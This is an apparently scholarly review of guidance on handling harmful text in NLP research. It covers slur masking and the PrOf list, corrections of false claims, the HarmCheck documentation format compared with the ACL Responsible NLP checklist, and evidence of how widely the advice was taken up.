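Vidgen's joint papers from that year, which all predate the 2022 guidance, also varied in how they masked offensive words. Nozza and Hovy quote two of them as examples of unmasked abuse, whereas HateCheck masked even some words that are offensive only in certain contexts.

Nozza and Hovy found papers for their survey by searching the proceedings for asterisks and hash signs. Where a conference had not put all its papers in one file, they looked for words such as "hate" and "toxic" in titles and abstracts. The symbol search finds papers that mask words, but it can miss those that print slurs in full or use placeholders. The survey is therefore good evidence of how inconsistently authors mask words, but it can't show what share of authors mask them.

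Their figure for warnings has a similar problem. They report that fewer than 20% of papers had a disclaimer about offensive content, and that most of those papers did no masking. A search for asterisks would tend to miss papers with a disclaimer but no masking, so the true share of papers with disclaimers may have been higher.

Masking also makes papers harder to understand for people who learned English as a foreign language. Schools don't teach slurs, and it's hard to search for a word with letters missing. Nozza and Hovy, who aren't native English speakers, have both had this difficulty. They didn't test readers, so their work doesn't show how often masking stops people from understanding a word, but some of the masking they cite is hard to defend. One paper reduced two insults in a sentence to their initials, so even a native speaker has to guess what they are.

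They propose that everyone mask only a word's first vowel or, in a compound insult, the first vowel of the offensive part. To support this, they built PrOf, a list of 203 entries in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Each entry gives the word, its masked form, language and part of speech, and a link to a definition, usually in the multilingual dictionary BabelNet. They started with the English profanities in their survey, used BabelNet to find related terms in the other languages, and had native speakers check the results. A software package masks words automatically and can restore them.

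PrOf keeps the words it covers understandable when masked, but it will always lag behind new slurs and has no entries for most languages. It is much less certain that it spares readers any distress. The easier a masked word is to recognise, the less the mask protects anyone who finds the word painful. Nozza and Hovy themselves acknowledge that a masked word still conveys negative emotion. In Park and colleagues' experiment with moderators, covering or rewording parts of hateful comments didn't improve people's mood, although that was a different kind of masking.

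The better reasons for masking a slur are to show courtesy to the people it targets and to avoid adding more copies of it to the internet, where language model developers may collect them as training data. Authors who need readers to know the exact word should mask the first vowel. When only the structure of the sentence matters, a placeholder such as [SLUR] hides more without confusing readers.

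Nozza and Hovy recommend an italic disclaimer at the end of the abstract, even in papers that mask every profanity. Their own paper has a warning there, but a table of masked insults appears on the same page, so readers may see the examples before they finish the warning. The 2022 rule about leaving a page between the warning and the examples should prevent this.

### Correcting false claims

Masking doesn't help with misinformation, because the harm lies in the claim rather than in any one word. Citing a study of repeated headlines by Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, Kirk and colleagues write that repetition makes people more likely to accept false claims "even when the reader knows they are false". That goes further than the experiments, which found that repetition made headlines seem more accurate even when a label said that fact-checkers disputed them. A reader who sees such a label doesn't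 necessarily know that the headline is false.

Still, the result is a problem for the advice to flag false claims, since it suggests a label alone doesn't cancel the effect of repetition. Fuller corrections do better. Psychologists have generally found that corrections lower belief in a false claim, although some of its influence tends to remain. Corrections also work better when they explain what is true instead of only denying what is false, which supports the recommendation to print the true claim with a reference. However, much of this research concerns news stories and the general public, and specialists who read a paper on misinformation already expect the quoted claims to be false.

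The correction also needs to be close to the claim. Derczynski and colleagues wanted disclaimers beside the examples so that people who skim would see them. Closeness also helps with screenshots, which will usually include a correction in the same box as the false claim but probably not one in a footnote. If the exact wording isn't under study, authors can avoid most of the problem by stating what is true and briefly describing the false claim instead of quoting it.

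## What does HarmCheck ask for, and how widely was the paper taken up?

HarmCheck turns the paper's advice into a short document that authors write about their own study. It has five fields, each with a few questions to help authors get started.

| Field | Questions for the authors |
|---|---|
| Risk of harm protocol | What are the risks, and to whom? How did the team protect researchers, annotators and others who handled the data? |
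| Preview | Does a clearly visible warning come at least a page before the first example? Do warnings on sections, tables or figures name the kind of harm? |
| Distance | Does the harmful text look different from the authors' own words? Have they quoted only the shortest or most relevant part? |
| Disclaim | Where does the harmful text come from? Have the authors explicitly disclaimed what it claims? |
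| Respect | Have the authors removed details and images that identify people? |

In the preprint, Derczynski and colleagues had a sixth field, "replace", which asked whether a rebuttal appeared near each harmful example.

Authors answer each field in prose. The format follows the data statement, which describes where a dataset's text came from and who produced and labelled it, and the model card, a similar document for a trained model. A HarmCheck can extend either document or stand alone. Kirk and colleagues describe it as a documentation standard and did not want it to become a compliance form.

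Written answers give readers more information than ticked boxes, since "yes" to a question about annotators' welfare could mean weekly counselling or a single email. However, HarmCheck sets no minimum standard, so a team with very weak precautions could honestly complete every field. It also has no separate field for harassment after publication, although the paper gives advice on it. None of the three completed examples lists such harassment as a risk, even though one concerns a paper by Kirk, who had already been through a wave of abuse over earlier work.

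### The three completed examples

The paper's appendix applies HarmCheck to three existing studies. One is the 2021 audit in which Birhane and others found pornography, depictions of rape and ethnic slurs in an automatically collected dataset of images and captions. The auditors held regular check-ins and took turns with the worst material. They blurred the offensive images and moved them to an appendix behind a blank page, so readers could choose not to look. Their screenshots kept the interface of the dataset's website visible, which made the source clear.

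They also worked in isolation to protect bystanders, which conflicts with the paper's advice against working alone. Regular check-ins help, but researchers are still alone when they open the worst files. The completed form does not discuss this conflict.

The second example is a 2022 paper by Kirk, Vidgen and others on hate expressed through emoji. It has a red warning after the abstract and another before the section that quotes hateful sentences, which appear in grey. Other examples use placeholders for the targeted group. The authors masked the first vowel of slurs but couldn't do the same for an emoji, because an asterisk would hide the whole character. They wrote all the examples for the study, so there were no social media users to identify.

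Kirk and colleagues find more to improve in the third, a 2016 study by Zubiaga and others of how rumours spread on social media. Zubiaga and others hide usernames, give the true story behind each rumour and identify which claims are false, but they don't disclaim the rumours where they quote them. Kirk and colleagues suggest adding an explicit statement that the examples are false and do not reflect the authors' views. However, some rumours turn out to be true, and the study aimed to label which ones did, so a blanket notice could mislead readers. Printing "true", "false" or "unverified" beside each rumour would be safer.

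The four authors completed all these forms for existing papers. Two of the papers were partly their own, so they knew how those teams had worked. For the rumour study, by contrast, the form lists several risks but no steps to protect the people who read and labelled the posts. Perhaps the team took none, or an outsider couldn't tell from the published article. The examples show that the fields fit quite different kinds of research, but not whether starting a HarmCheck at the planning stage changes how a team behaves, which would be the best reason to use one.

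### How it compares with the ACL checklist

Most authors in the field already have to fill in a checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, includes a Responsible NLP checklist in its submission form. Authors answer yes or no, then name the section that contains the information or justify its absence. A justified "no" is acceptable, but submissions that systematically omit both sections and justifications face rejection without review.

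The chairs of the NAACL 2022 conference developed this checklist with others, mainly from earlier checklists. HarmCheck did not inspire it, and Derczynski and colleagues cited the checklist in their preprint. ACL Rolling Review last revised the checklist for October 2024, and forms published in 2026 contain the same questions.

HarmCheck and the ACL's checklist overlap mainly on annotators and privacy. The ACL asks for the full instructions given to annotators, including any disclaimers about risk, and its guidance says that people who might see offensive content should ideally be warned. It also asks about pay, consent, ethics review and annotators' demographics, which HarmCheck doesn't cover directly. But it has no specific question about support during the work or researchers' own exposure, and it doesn't ask about warnings to readers, the formatting of harmful examples or the masking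 of slurs.

The ACL's checklist is better at catching harmful text that researchers weren't looking for. Anyone who uses a dataset has to report whether they checked it for offensive content and for information that identifies people. This would include a team training a part-of-speech tagger on web pages, whereas HarmCheck is only for people who study harmful text. Under the ACL's guidance, authors should also discuss possible harms if a search could still identify the people who wrote the text. On this point, HarmCheck covers only the removal of personal details.

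A compulsory form doesn't guarantee useful answers. Completed checklists were visible only during review until EMNLP 2025, when they began to appear as appendices to accepted papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, completed one for a survey of NLP for social good. They ticked the question about limitations and left every other numbered question blank, including a mandatory one about potential risks. Many of the blanks are understandable, since a literature survey may involve no annotators or experiments. This is only one case, but it shows that a paper can pass review with a nearly empty form.

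Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Who Annotates in NLP?* They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at ACL venues between 2018 and 2025. For each task, they calculated the share of relevant details that the authors had reported, such as how they recruited annotators. They compared the trend before and after the checklist was introduced in 2022.

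Reporting had been improving steadily before 2022, rose modestly that year, and then improved more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement from the checklist. They suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, and that a similar one at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 may have influenced reporting earlier. Their design can't establish cause, because nobody knows how reporting would have developed without the checklist.

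Authors still rarely reported some details. They stated how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks, but whether they trained them for only 18.7%. Papers on subjective and social topics, including hate speech, were not systematically better at reporting overall. The audit covers matters such as pay, workload and quality control but not annotators' wellbeing, so it is only indirect evidence about HarmCheck. Still, if a compulsory checklist produced no clear jump in reporting, a voluntary one is unlikely to change much by itself.

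### HarmCheck applied to a later paper

A competition to detect online sexism gave Kirk and Vidgen an early chance to use their own advice. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Nineteen trained annotators, all women, labelled the comments as sexist or not and sorted the sexist ones into finer categories.

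The paper cites the 2022 advice in its "Ethical Risks and Harm Statement", just before the references. The data statement in the appendix doesn't cite the 2022 paper, and the paper doesn't include a completed HarmCheck under the five headings. However, it contains most of the information, so a reader could fill in the fields from the text.

The paper by Kirk, Yin and colleagues does fairly well on the risk of harm protocol. They identify annotators, readers and the women targeted by the posts as people at risk. They kept in touch with annotators through a group messaging forum, monitored their welfare and surveyed them at the end. Overall, the annotators said they had adequate support. Some may have needed it more than others, since seven of the 12 who answered a separate background survey had been targets of online sexism.

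The paper doesn't state how many comments anyone could label in a day. Three people labelled each comment, so the average annotator handled about 3,150 comments over two months, of which roughly 770 were sexist. Some annotators asked for a workshop on the findings, which the authors promised to hold "in the coming months". The labelling took place in spring 2022 and the paper appeared in July 2023, so the workshop, if it took place, came more than a year after the labelling.

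The harm statement also doesn't mention the researchers' or competitors' exposure to the material. Two of the authors helped settle disagreements between annotators, and two inspected 100 posts that the best systems had misclassified. People registered 599 accounts for access to the data, and the organisers supplied two million unlabelled posts as well as the labelled ones. HarmCheck's first question, about who is at risk, should have brought both groups to mind.

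For preview, a warning appears directly below the abstract, and the first examples come two pages later, which is more than the recommended gap. But the warning mentions only "sexist language", and the first two examples are a threat to kill women and a statement that endorses rape. A reader who expected insults or stereotypes would be poorly prepared for these.

The paper prints its examples in italics to distance them from the authors' words. The main table gives one example for each of 11 types of sexism, and the error analysis quotes ten more sentences in full. Each illustrates a different point, so the number is defensible, although some could be shorter. As for "disclaim", the authors explain that the table's examples are edited from earlier literature. The sentences in the error analysis are from the dataset, but the authors don't say whether each came from Reddit or Gab.

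Respect is the weakest field. The authors replaced usernames with generic tokens, but anyone could still search for the quoted sentences. They also say they replaced vowels in slurs with asterisks "where possible", but in the table's row on gendered insults they masked a word in the definition and printed it in full in the example beside it. The example didn't need the full spelling, so this looks like an oversight. A final check against HarmCheck might well have caught it, particularly with the preprint's version, which asked explicitly about starring out slurs.

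The paper cites the 2022 work once more, on the psychological harm of labelling. Kirk, Yin and colleagues recommend training models further on unlabelled posts, which lets developers improve them without asking people to label more. They tested this on several models, scoring each from 0 to 1 on a combination of how many cases it found and how often it was right. The extra training raised their strongest model from 0.48 to 0.59 on four broad categories of sexism, and from 0.15 to 0.32 on 11 finer ones. It made no difference to the simpler task of deciding whether a post was sexist, and a smaller model got slightly worse on the four categories.

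### Evidence of uptake

The SemEval paper is clear evidence that somebody used the advice, but two of its four authors, Kirk and Vidgen, had helped write that advice. Even here, it is hard to say what the 2022 paper changed, because the annotators worked in spring 2022, around the time the preprint appeared, and Kirk and Vidgen were probably applying the same ideas to both projects. The paper's influence is clearer in the harm statement, which they wrote later and explicitly based on it.

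Citations are a poor measure of this kind of influence. An author may cite the paper for its protocol, its definition of harmful text or just the observation that abuse is unpleasant to read. A citation count would include the SemEval paper but would not show that its authors followed much of the advice without completing the form. The Mozilla Foundation, Birhane's employer, lists the paper by Kirk and colleagues in its research library, but that is publicity, not adoption.

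Similar precautions in later projects, such as HarmPot and STEMTOX, are weak evidence too that the paper was taken up. Vidgen and others had published guidelines in 2019, and content moderation companies faced the same problem. Several teams could have developed the same precautions independently or learned them from older sources.

A completed HarmCheck would be much better evidence of uptake, but such forms are hard to find outside the paper's own appendix. Searching for the name would miss authors who put the same information in an ethics statement, as Kirk and Vidgen did in 2023. The form may be rare mainly because authors who take the advice seriously can follow it without the form, and they already have to complete the ACL's own form. The ACL has no general rule requiring a HarmCheck, so reviewers who want one have no standard to enforce. Two of its creators didn't publish one for a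 dataset of sexist abuse, which suggests that even sympathetic authors see little need for a separate document.

Rules at conferences and workshops could matter more, because authors have to follow them. The most relevant are those of the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH), which focuses on research into abusive language. WOAH (2026) scheduled its tenth edition for 29 October 2026, alongside EMNLP. Its policy on reporting examples calls for a warning before offensive content, asterisks in the middle of slurs and swear words, and no excessive lists of examples. It goes further than HarmCheck by generally recommending invented posts that keep the features of real ones, so that nobody can trace the original users. In one call for papers, WOAH told authors that all submissions should follow its policies.

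This policy seems to predate the 2022 paper, so it should not be counted as an effect of that paper. The policy has no date, but the newest work it cites is a 2019 paper on abusive content detection by Vidgen and others. Vidgen also co-edited the *Proceedings of the 5th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH 2021)* (2021) and the *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)* (2022). The workshop and the 2022 paper therefore share people as well as ideas, and the workshop may have influenced HarmCheck.
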